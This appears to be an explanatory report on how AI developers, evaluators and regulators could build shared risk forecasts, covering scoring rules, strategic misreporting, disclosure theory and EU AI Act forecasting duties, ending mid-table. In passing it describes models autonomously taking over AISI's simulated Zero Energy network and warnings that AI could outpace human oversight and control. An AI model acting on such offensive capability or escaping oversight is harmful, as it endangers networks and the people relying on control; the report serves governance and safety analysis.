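# Shared AI risk forecasts built by developers, evaluators and regulators

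## What a shared AI risk forecast is and who would build it

An AI risk forecast estimates when AI systems will become capable of some serious harm, how likely that harm is, or how large it would be. Three groups make and rely on these forecasts. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators are outside bodies that test those models or estimate their risks. Some are private, and others are government bodies that cannot impose penalties, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Regulators are public authorities that can impose duties or penalties on developers, such as the European Commission's AI Office. A shared forecasting tool is a model, a series of forecasts or a dashboard that at least two of these groups contribute to or rely on.

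As of early December 2026, developers, evaluators and regulators do not appear to have built a forecasting tool together. The case for one is that each group holds only part of the relevant knowledge.

### What each party knows

Developers, evaluators and regulators all need to know, for example, when a developer's next model will be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer needs the answer before it chooses safeguards and a release date. The evaluator needs it to have a hard enough test ready, and the regulator needs it to judge how long hospitals, banks and ministries have to prepare.

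AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, and the first models it tried solved it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard.

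A developer can foresee more of the risks from its models than anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers know and outsiders don't: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Developers also know their plans for the next training run and have records of how people use their current models. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and it widens when a company uses its best models internally. Inc. Russia reports that AISI warned the British prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly do this for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. The same letter cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Only Anthropic could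 have produced that figure, which comes from its own assessment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company could reveal about such models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

An evaluator has a different advantage because it can run the same test on models from several companies. AISI gets access to some models before launch and plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' systems. An evaluator can also follow a trend across generations of models. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February. The evaluator also knows the weak points of its own test. In Zero Energy,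 the models ran with their safeguards switched off, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Anyone who puts "solved in every completed run" into a forecast without those facts will misread it. It is less clear whether they will overestimate or underestimate the models, since AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do. An evaluator usually cannot see the model after next. It also needs the developer's permission to work, and Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

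Governments hold the evidence of what happens outside the laboratory. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. The centre is an advisory body, but regulators also receive reports. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to report serious incidents to the AI Office and to send it a report on each of their most advanced models before launch. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Governments also have intelligence services, and *The Closing Window* (2026) urges them to follow AI progress in other countries, since disclosures from domestic companies don't help with that.

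*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. According to the paper, a regulator needs facts about a system's computing power, capabilities and use to show that its rules cover the system, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the rules apply.

Companies also define "a dangerous-capability threshold" differently, an obstacle that more disclosure would not remove. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) observes that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Two parties can therefore agree about every fact and still give different dates for "the threshold". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting misuse thresholds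 by the harm expected beyond them, which requires something more complex than a date.

### Probabilities, risk models and dashboards

In this field, "forecast" can mean at least three products, so a developer, an evaluator and a regulator can misunderstand each other if they have different ones in mind.

A probability of a dated event consists of an event, a deadline and a number, such as a 40% chance that some publicly released model will break into Zero Energy with its safeguards on before July 2027 (an invented figure). Everybody must later be able to agree on whether the event happened, and events that meet this condition are hard to define. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It extrapolates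 from the length of the coding tasks that models complete, from how much AI speeds up engineers, and from revenue. The definition captures something important, but it depends on a choice that companies may never face, so observers could dispute for a long time whether the Automated Coder had arrived.

A risk model computes expected harm, for instance the yearly loss that AI-assisted break-ins cause to mid-sized firms. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as two tasks done together: laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating likelihood and severity along that path. One simple version, which they take from Wisakanto and colleagues, multiplies three probabilities:

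P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01, a 1% chance. If the harm would cost £200 million, the expected loss is £2 million. A single party struggles to fill in the formula because the information is spread across several parties. Developers and evaluators know most about the first factor. Estimating the second requires usage records, which the developer keeps, and knowledge of criminals' intentions, about which police and intelligence services know something. The third depends on the state of defences in thousands of organisations. A test result such as Zero Energy is mainly evidence about the first factor, and Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot stand in for the risk.

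A dashboard displays indicators and updates them. It might show the longest cyber task that each company's best model can complete, without giving any probability or estimate of harm. Readers then have to infer the risk themselves, which *The Closing Window* considers difficult even for governments, because benchmarks often miss important capabilities and research on how attacks would unfold is at an early stage.

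Real products mix these forms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard, but it displays probabilities of catastrophic events, estimated every week by a group of AI models that search the web. Calling it a "risk dashboard" is accurate but doesn't tell readers how the numbers were produced. The difference matters because each form helps with a different decision. A probability with a date helps a ministry decide how fast to prepare, a risk model helps it judge whether a risk is low enough to accept, and a dashboard mostly shows that something has changed since last month.

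### Where the numbers come from

Most of the quantities involved have no long record of past cases to count, so forecasters turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. They might ask a security expert how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of an attack if they had a model that solves tasks of a given difficulty. In the Delphi method, which Touzet and colleagues describe, panel members answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons, and the members revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a forceful or senior member from swaying the others, but it does less about biases that the whole panel shares. People judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, so a panel that met in the week after the Zero Energy announcement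 might well give higher numbers than the same panel a month earlier, and only part of the rise would reflect the evidence.

An ensemble forecast combines several forecasts into one, usually by taking their mean or median. If three forecasters put the chance of an event at 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%, because the mean gives more weight to the outlier. Combining helps when the forecasters err in different directions. It helps much less when they have read the same reports or, in the case of AI forecasters, were trained on much the same text. The forecasts must also concern the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades alongside an expert panel's estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related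 catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These estimates cover different outcomes over different periods, so their average would not be the probability of any particular event.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an evaluator makes twenty forecasts about whether particular models will pass particular tests within six months, giving ten events a 20% chance and ten an 80% chance. If two events in the first group and eight in the second happen, the evaluator is perfectly calibrated on this record. A colleague who gave all twenty events a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, because ten of them happened, but those forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which model needs safeguards first. Calibration is therefore a minimum requirement, and a forecast must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

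If five of the 20% events had happened instead of two, the evaluator would probably have been understating the risk, because five or more would happen only about 3% of the time if the true chances were 20% and the events were independent. This kind of check fails for rare events. Even if a hundred independent forecasts of 0.3% were all correct, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the events happened, so a clean record would barely distinguish a good forecaster from one who underestimates the risk. In practice, forecasters earn their reputation on frequent, short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies its use of AI models partly by their results on ForecastBench, a test on which the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. These results are a fair reason to take the models seriously, but it is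 an assumption that such skill, in models or human experts, carries over to catastrophes that have never happened.

### Degrees of participation

How much a party's involvement matters depends on what it is allowed to decide. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) distinguish projects that consult people, include them in deliberation, collaborate with them on the design, or let them own the process. They examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the model itself, meaning its type and features, its objective, or its decision cut-off. The distinction between these kinds of participation also applies to risk forecasting, though the proportions may not, because the participants were mostly users and affected communities,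 who have far less leverage than a company with secret data or an authority with the power to fine.

The useful degrees of involvement are slightly different for a risk forecast. A consulted party comments on a draft or answers a questionnaire, and others decide what to do with its answers. A party that supplies data has more influence than it may seem, because it can choose what to leave out, but it has no say in how the modellers use what it sends. A party that chooses the model's structure decides which harms count, which steps lead to them, where to set the thresholds and how to handle missing figures. A party that controls the result decides whether to publish a number, when and in what words, and what follows from it.

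A party can have the last of these degrees without the others. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. All three parties take part, but the developer chooses the structure and supplies the private data, and the regulator comes in at the end with the power to refuse. Whether that counts as building a forecast together is debatable, since it looks more like the developer preparing a forecast for others to check.

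Recent efforts fall even further short of a shared forecast. On 1 December 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and partners in an industry alliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes a set of shared risk definitions, tests and training methods, and an independent benchmarking firm has already added the definitions to its safety index. No regulator appears among the contributors, and the tools measure and reduce weaknesses in models instead of forecasting harm. A letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November comes closer to a pooled forecast. AISI used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research bodies, as well as its own three years of testing, but the companies only supplied data and AISI drew the conclusions.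 Burnham read a parliamentary committee the central conclusion, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". That sentence, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, gives no date or probability.

Five questions make it possible to compare arrangements as unlike as these:

1. Who shaped the model? The answer names whoever chose the harms, the steps and the thresholds, and leaves out those who only commented on them.
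2. Who supplied private information, such as unreleased test results, usage records or incident reports, and could they hold some of it back?
3. Who could check it? Checking takes enough access to data and method to recompute the result. Reading a published figure is not enough.
4. Who owns it, in the sense of being able to alter it, publish it or shut it down?
5. What decision is it known to have changed?

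The last question is usually the hardest to answer. On the day Burnham cited AISI's letter, he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter may have prompted the committee, or the government may have wanted one anyway and found the letter useful. Finding out would require a record of what ministers intended before they read the letter.

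## Why the parties may misreport what they know

Pooling the knowledge of developers, evaluators and regulators helps only if each party reports what it believes. Each can gain by misreporting, because the forecast may determine whether a developer must pay for a safeguard, whether an evaluator keeps its access, or who takes the blame for a disaster. Economists and computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone forecast AI risk, and their results help show when to trust a forecast from interested parties.

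### Scoring rules and a stake in the decision

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome and gives the forecaster a number. The best known is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write it as

S(q, y) = −(q − y)²

where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is −1. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of

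−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report has no effect on the first term on the right. The second term, (q − p)², is the expected loss from shading, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the single best report, and merely proper if honesty does at least as well as any other report. Being merely proper is a weak property. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying every forecaster $5 is also proper, although it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

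The expected penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so small lies are penalized very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three parties forecast whether criminals will use a certain model in a serious attack within a year. The developer must install a control costing $5 million if the pooled probability reaches 0.28. The developer believes the probability is 0.30, the evaluator reports 0.25 and the regulator reports 0.35. If the developer reports honestly, the mean and the median are both 0.30 and the control applies. If the forecasts are pooled by median, the developer can avoid the control by reporting just under 0.28, which then becomes the middle value. If they are pooled by mean, it has to report just under 0.24, since (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.28.

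| Pooling rule | Report that avoids the control | Expected loss of score | Value of one unit of score that keeps the report honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | just under 0.28 | 0.0004 | $12.5 billion |
| Mean | just under 0.24 | 0.0036 | $1.4 billion |

The last column divides $5 million by the loss of score. At $12.5 billion per unit of score, an honest developer would end up $5 billion worse off if the attack happened than if it didn't, to protect a decision worth $5 million. No regulator will run such a scheme. Regulators won't detect the lie from a track record either, because it takes about 2,100 independent events before an observed frequency of 30% is two standard errors from a forecast of 28%.

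The median does worse than the mean here, despite its resistance to outliers. The developer's report is the middle value, and while it remains so, any change in it moves the median by the same amount but the mean by only a third as much. The median does limit the effect of extreme reports, since it cannot fall below 0.25 whatever the developer reports, whereas a report of zero would bring the mean down to 0.20.

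The example assumes that the developer knows the threshold and the other two reports, and that it sees no benefit to itself in the control. A real developer loses customers and faces lawsuits if criminals misuse its model, so it may want the control anyway. It also has a reputation to protect in later rounds, though a lie of two percentage points puts that reputation at little risk.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed this kind of conflict in general. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and holds a ceremony in the park if the chance is low or in a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster's relative owns the hall. An ordinary scoring rule fails because it leaves out what the forecaster gains from the decision, so Boutilier subtracts that gain from the payment. In the developer's case, the regulator would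 either pay it $5 million whenever the control applies or charge it $5 million whenever the control does not. The developer then has no financial interest in the decision, and even a tiny reward for accuracy is enough to make it report honestly.

Compensation works only if the regulator knows how much the developer has at stake. Boutilier proves that if the regulator knows the forecaster's gains to within some margin, the benefit from lying is at most twice that margin. Even a small margin leaves room for small lies. If the regulator underestimates the cost of the control by $100,000, a unit of score must still be worth $250 million to deter the developer from lowering its forecast from 0.30 to just under 0.28. The developer is also the main source of information about that cost, and compensation would give it a reason to exaggerate.

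Boutilier finds that the incentive to misreport peaks at the boundary between two decisions, where the decision-maker is nearly indifferent and loses little by choosing wrongly. A developer whose true forecast was 0.60 would have to give up 0.1024 of expected score to bring the median under 0.28, and $49 million per unit of score would deter it. But a wrong choice near 0.28 does little harm only if the costs and benefits of the control balance there. If negotiators picked 0.28 as a compromise, a small lie could do a lot of damage.

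The regulator's 0.35 may also be a misreport. Officials face inquiries much less often for imposing an unnecessary control than for allowing a disaster, because it is hard to prove that no attack would have happened without the control. Suppose the regulator believes the probability is 0.25, as the evaluator does. Honest reports would then be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and the control would not apply under either pooling rule. The regulator could trigger it by reporting 0.28 under a median, for an expected loss of 0.0009, or 0.29 under a mean, for an expected loss of 0.0016. If nobody scored its report, it would lose nothing. A regulator that sets the threshold has less need to exaggerate, since it can lower the threshold instead, but it may still want a high pooled number to show to a court or a minister.

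The direction of an evaluator's bias is harder to guess. An evaluator has a reason to report a low risk if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model, or a high risk if its grants depend on public concern about AI. Evaluators embedded in a company see more of the evidence but may depend more on that company. An evaluator can give in to such pressure without lying by choosing the more convenient of two defensible readings of a test, for example when judging how much a misconfigured router helped the models in Zero Energy.

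### What a regulator can learn from claims it cannot check

Most AI risk forecasts are not scored. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication between parties with different interests into two groups. In models of verifiable disclosure, a party can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. In models of cheap talk, a party can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it.

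*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, models a sender who knows more than a receiver and sends them a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. The risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator sets the strictness of its rules equal to the risk it expects, and the developer wants them to be 0.1 less strict than the true risk warrants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report 0.1 less than the true risk. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 back, the developer would subtract more, and the regulator could no longer learn anything about the risk from the figures.

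If the developer wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than the regulator does, it can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The regulator responds with a strictness of 0.35 to the first and 0.85 to the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose true risk is exactly 0.7 would like 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. Developers with less risk prefer the first message and those with more prefer the second, so both messages are believable. With a difference of 0.01, up to seven messages are possible, and with 0.25 or more the developer cannot communicate anything. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the parties' preferences are more similar.

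A small penalty for misreporting does little to make reports more informative. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) shows that as the penalty shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk, where there is no penalty at all. An expected loss of 0.0004 on a score with no money attached is presumably close to that limit. A regulator that receives "4.2%" from a developer with a large stake should therefore read it as something like "on the low side", despite its apparent precision.

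### When silence is informative

A regulator can learn much more when a developer can hide evidence but not fake it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

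In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for what he calls games of persuasion, in which a salesman or a regulated firm tries to influence a buyer or a regulator by choosing which data to show. A firm can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium it is never judged worse than its full evidence warrants. The regulator's expectations are right on average, so firms cannot on average be judged better than their evidence warrants. Every firm is therefore judged exactly as its evidence warrants, and hiding data gains it nothing.

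Applied to AI, this argument would let regulators treat every unpublished test as a bad result and wait for developers to publish, but only under strict conditions. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a statement afterwards at no cost. This is true of "there are ten oranges in this box" but not of a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. "Our safeguards are robust" resembles the doctor's claim. Milgrom adds that the regulator must be able to detect withholding, which in effect means verifying the sentence "I have reported everything I know."

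AI regulators often cannot do that, since they may not know which internal systems exist, let alone which tests the developer ran on them. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a developer ran a certain test. If the test was run, it was equally likely to indicate a risk of 10% or 50%. A developer with the good result publishes it, so silence can mean either a bad result or no test, and a sensible regulator puts the risk at about 37%. A developer with the bad result gains by staying silent, because the regulator would have put the risk at 50% if it had known the test was run.

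Developers may also withhold results when the regulator has too little time to review them all. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, if a developer had 40 test results and the regulator had time to read only five, the developer would report the five most reassuring. The regulator wouldn't be fooled, because it would assume that the other 35 were no better than the worst of those five, but it wouldn't learn how much worse they were.

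Grossman also considers claims that are too expensive to check. A seller can offer a warranty against an event everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. Similarly, an AI developer could back its claim that its risk is low by accepting liability for the harm. Grossman's model requires that the probability of the event depend only on the seller's quality. This is roughly true of a car breaking down but not of a cyberattack, which also depends on the attackers' skill and the victims' defences. The developer must also be able to pay, and the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets.

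Adding more informed parties to a forecast may not improve it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions, one party's openness encourages the other's if parties lose something by concealing or falsifying information. But if they lose something by disclosing it, each party discloses less when it expects the other to disclose more, and the receiver can end up worse off with two informed parties than with one. An evaluator that must spend months preparing results for publication may well leave disclosure to the developer, and the developer may likewise leave it to the evaluator.

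### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A risk forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If a regulator responds to a forecast of a 30% chance of an attack by imposing a control, and the control prevents the attack, the forecast will look too high. Computer scientists call forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict performative.

In some cases no single forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues give a deliberately simple example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the authorities order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing, which reduces the true chance to zero, while a forecast of 20% leads to no action, and the true chance is 100%. Any other single forecast is wrong for the same reason. Forecasters can avoid this by making two forecasts, 100% without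 distancing and 0% with it, which are both correct whatever the authorities do.

Conditional forecasts of this kind work if the action they are conditional on accounts for every way the forecast affects the outcome. A published forecast of AI-assisted attacks might also lead hospitals to repair their software or help criminals choose a model, and a forecast conditional only on the regulator's control would not account for those effects. Boeken and colleagues mention another option from Covid forecasting, which is to forecast over a period too short for policy to change the result. That works better for forecasting weekly infections than for deciding whether to build a safeguard that takes a year.

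Performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict, also undermine scoring rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank, and whose readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, only a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% matches the true probability it produces. With the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, so the score gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely. The forecaster gets the best expected score by printing 100%, which raises the true probability to 94.6% and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

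Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never the honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. They also show that if a forecast has only a limited influence on a yes-or-no event, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to the honest one as desired, but that this is impossible for events with three or more outcomes.

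Conditional forecasts remove the influence on the outcome but are hard to score, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The company uses a decision market, in which experts revise a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports her belief about solar but falsely claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. She therefore gains by steering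 the company to the option she considers worse, even though she has no stake in solar or wind.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires the company to choose at random, with some chance of every action, and the scores to account for those chances. The score for an action chosen 1% of the time would be multiplied by 100. For AI, this would mean occasionally releasing a model without a control that is necessary according to the forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) observes that a human decision-maker often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and a safety regulator surely couldn't.

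Researchers have proposed several ways around the randomness. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a proxy, which the decision-maker uses to choose an action without a lottery. A regulator could ask experts whether the next model will take over a test network such as Zero Energy, and use their forecast to decide on the control. The proxy must be informative about the real harm and unaffected by the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest asking an expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, and rewarding her according to how well things turn out. That works if the expert has no preference among the actions, which rules out the developer. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring forecasters against each other, so that one can win only what another loses. A forecaster who makes the outcome easier to predict then helps her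 rivals as much as herself. This requires rivals who know about as much as she does, and an AI developer often has no such rivals.

### Conditions for checks and independence

Evidence is much easier to verify than beliefs. Nobody can prove that a developer's real estimate was 0.30, but an outsider can confirm that a model passed a test if the test is repeatable and the outsider can run the same version of the model. The outsider must also know that the test took place. A duty to list every test, even without the results, would partly restore Milgrom's condition, because a regulator could then treat a missing result as a bad one.

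An audit goes further and reconstructs the forecast from the underlying evidence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model in which forecasts influence yes-or-no events. Strictly proper scores fail to deter the expert from manipulating the outcome, and Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to do so. An audit needs an auditor who can form an independent estimate from the same evidence and who doesn't need the developer's goodwill to win the next contract. Even then, two competent analysts could easily differ by more than two percentage points, which is the gap between an honest report and a profitable one in the example of the $5 million control.

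Random checks save money because the regulator does not have to inspect everything. They deter a party that cares only about money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of a check and the chance that the check finds the problem, exceeds the gain from misreporting. If a developer saves $5 million by hiding a test result, the regulator checks one case in ten, and a check uncovers half of all hidden results, the penalty must exceed $100 million. That is a large fine, but less than 1% of the $12.5 billion per unit of score. The developer must also be unable to predict which cases the regulator will check, and must expect the regulator to collect the fine. If a party shades its stated beliefs instead, a check has almost no chance of detecting it, so no realistic fine would be enough.

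Separating forecasters from decision-makers works if the forecasters' pay, careers and access do not depend on the decision. Boutilier advises decision-makers to use experts who share their interests, have little stake in the decision, or can be compelled to take part. A duty to forecast, such as the EU's, compels developers to take part, but it guarantees only that they supply a number. Keeping the threshold secret is a weaker form of separation. Boutilier shows that it reduces the incentive to misreport but does not remove it, because an expert who is fairly sure where the threshold lies will still distort a forecast that falls close to it. Secrecy is also awkward for a regulator that must tell companies the rules in advance.

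A panel with no stake in the decision will still produce a biased forecast if it receives a biased selection of test results, so it also needs some way to check what the developer sends.

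## Forecasts and risk models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has led to two forecasting projects that involve a regulator. In the first, developers estimate when their models will become more dangerous and send the estimates to the European Commission's AI Office. Evaluators have no formal role in these estimates. In the second, the AI Office pays outside evaluators to build risk models with it, and developers are not known to take part.

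### What developers have to estimate

The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, a measure of computation. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice*. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

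Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and limits the risks from its models. In the framework, the company defines its own systemic risk tiers and uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be quantifiable, and at least one must be higher than any the company's models have reached.

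Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the chapter, the company also forecasts, for each risk with tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. For example, if its existing models have reached tier 2 for cyberattacks, it has to estimate when it will have a tier 3 model. That may be months before it sells the model. On that wording, the forecast also covers models that the company uses only internally, which regulators have the most trouble finding out about.

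The Code leaves the form of the estimate fairly open, so it may be a time range or a probability distribution, but the company must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company may consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that it produces with other developers. An industry average alone would not be enough, because the company still has to estimate when its own models will pass the tier.

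A time range is hard to check if it doesn't state how much probability it covers. Suppose a company forecasts its first tier 3 model "between July 2027 and December 2028" and the model arrives in March 2029. Nobody can tell how badly the forecast failed, because the company might have meant the range to contain 50% of the probability or 95%. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more useful format. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the timeline. If the company had put its 90th percentile at January 2029, the March arrival would fall in the latest tenth of its distribution, which should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster about one time in ten.

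Companies must review their Frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market and give reasons for any changes. A company that moved its median date from 2029 to 2027 would have to explain why. Over several years, the AI Office might learn more from these revisions than from any single estimate, because it would see which evidence leads a company to change its forecast.

### What companies have published

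Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their Framework within five business days of confirming it. Under the Code, they have to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary", so a company can comply without making any forecast dates public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one of these summaries. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It gives no date, range or probability for reaching the next tier. OpenAI may have included such estimates in the version it sent to the AI Office.

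OpenAI has published no tiers for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. Under the Code, a company needs estimates only where it has defined tiers. But a revised version of the template from METR (2025) suggests that a company could not avoid forecasts for the four main risks, which include manipulation, by leaving tiers undefined. On METR's reading, only other risks can go without tiers.

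Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". The framework has its own tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement of the framework covered the tiers, safeguards, model weight protection and incident response, but not timelines. From these descriptions, an outsider can see how the two companies classify risks, but not when either expects to reach its next tier.

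Companies have a reason to keep the dates private. If a company published a forecast such as "We expect a tier 3 cyber model by next spring", competitors would learn about its training plans and its customers might worry.

### Combining the companies' estimates

The Code's provision on aggregate forecasts could turn these separate estimates into a shared forecasting tool. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, is the natural place to build it. At its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed how to estimate when AI systems might reach more dangerous levels of capability. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. The Taskforce does not appear to have published such a forecast since.

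At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its approach to safety because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Neither CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) nor CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions aggregate forecasts. The clauses complicate forecasting because they make a developer's plans depend on when it expects its competitors to reach a tier. An industry forecast would help the developer judge this timing, but might also give it an early excuse to invoke the clause.

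The estimates are hard to combine mainly because companies define their tiers differently. Comparing OpenAI's tiers with those in METR's template, which is not a real company's policy, shows how far two reasonable sets of definitions can differ.

| Risk | OpenAI | METR's template |
|---|---|---|
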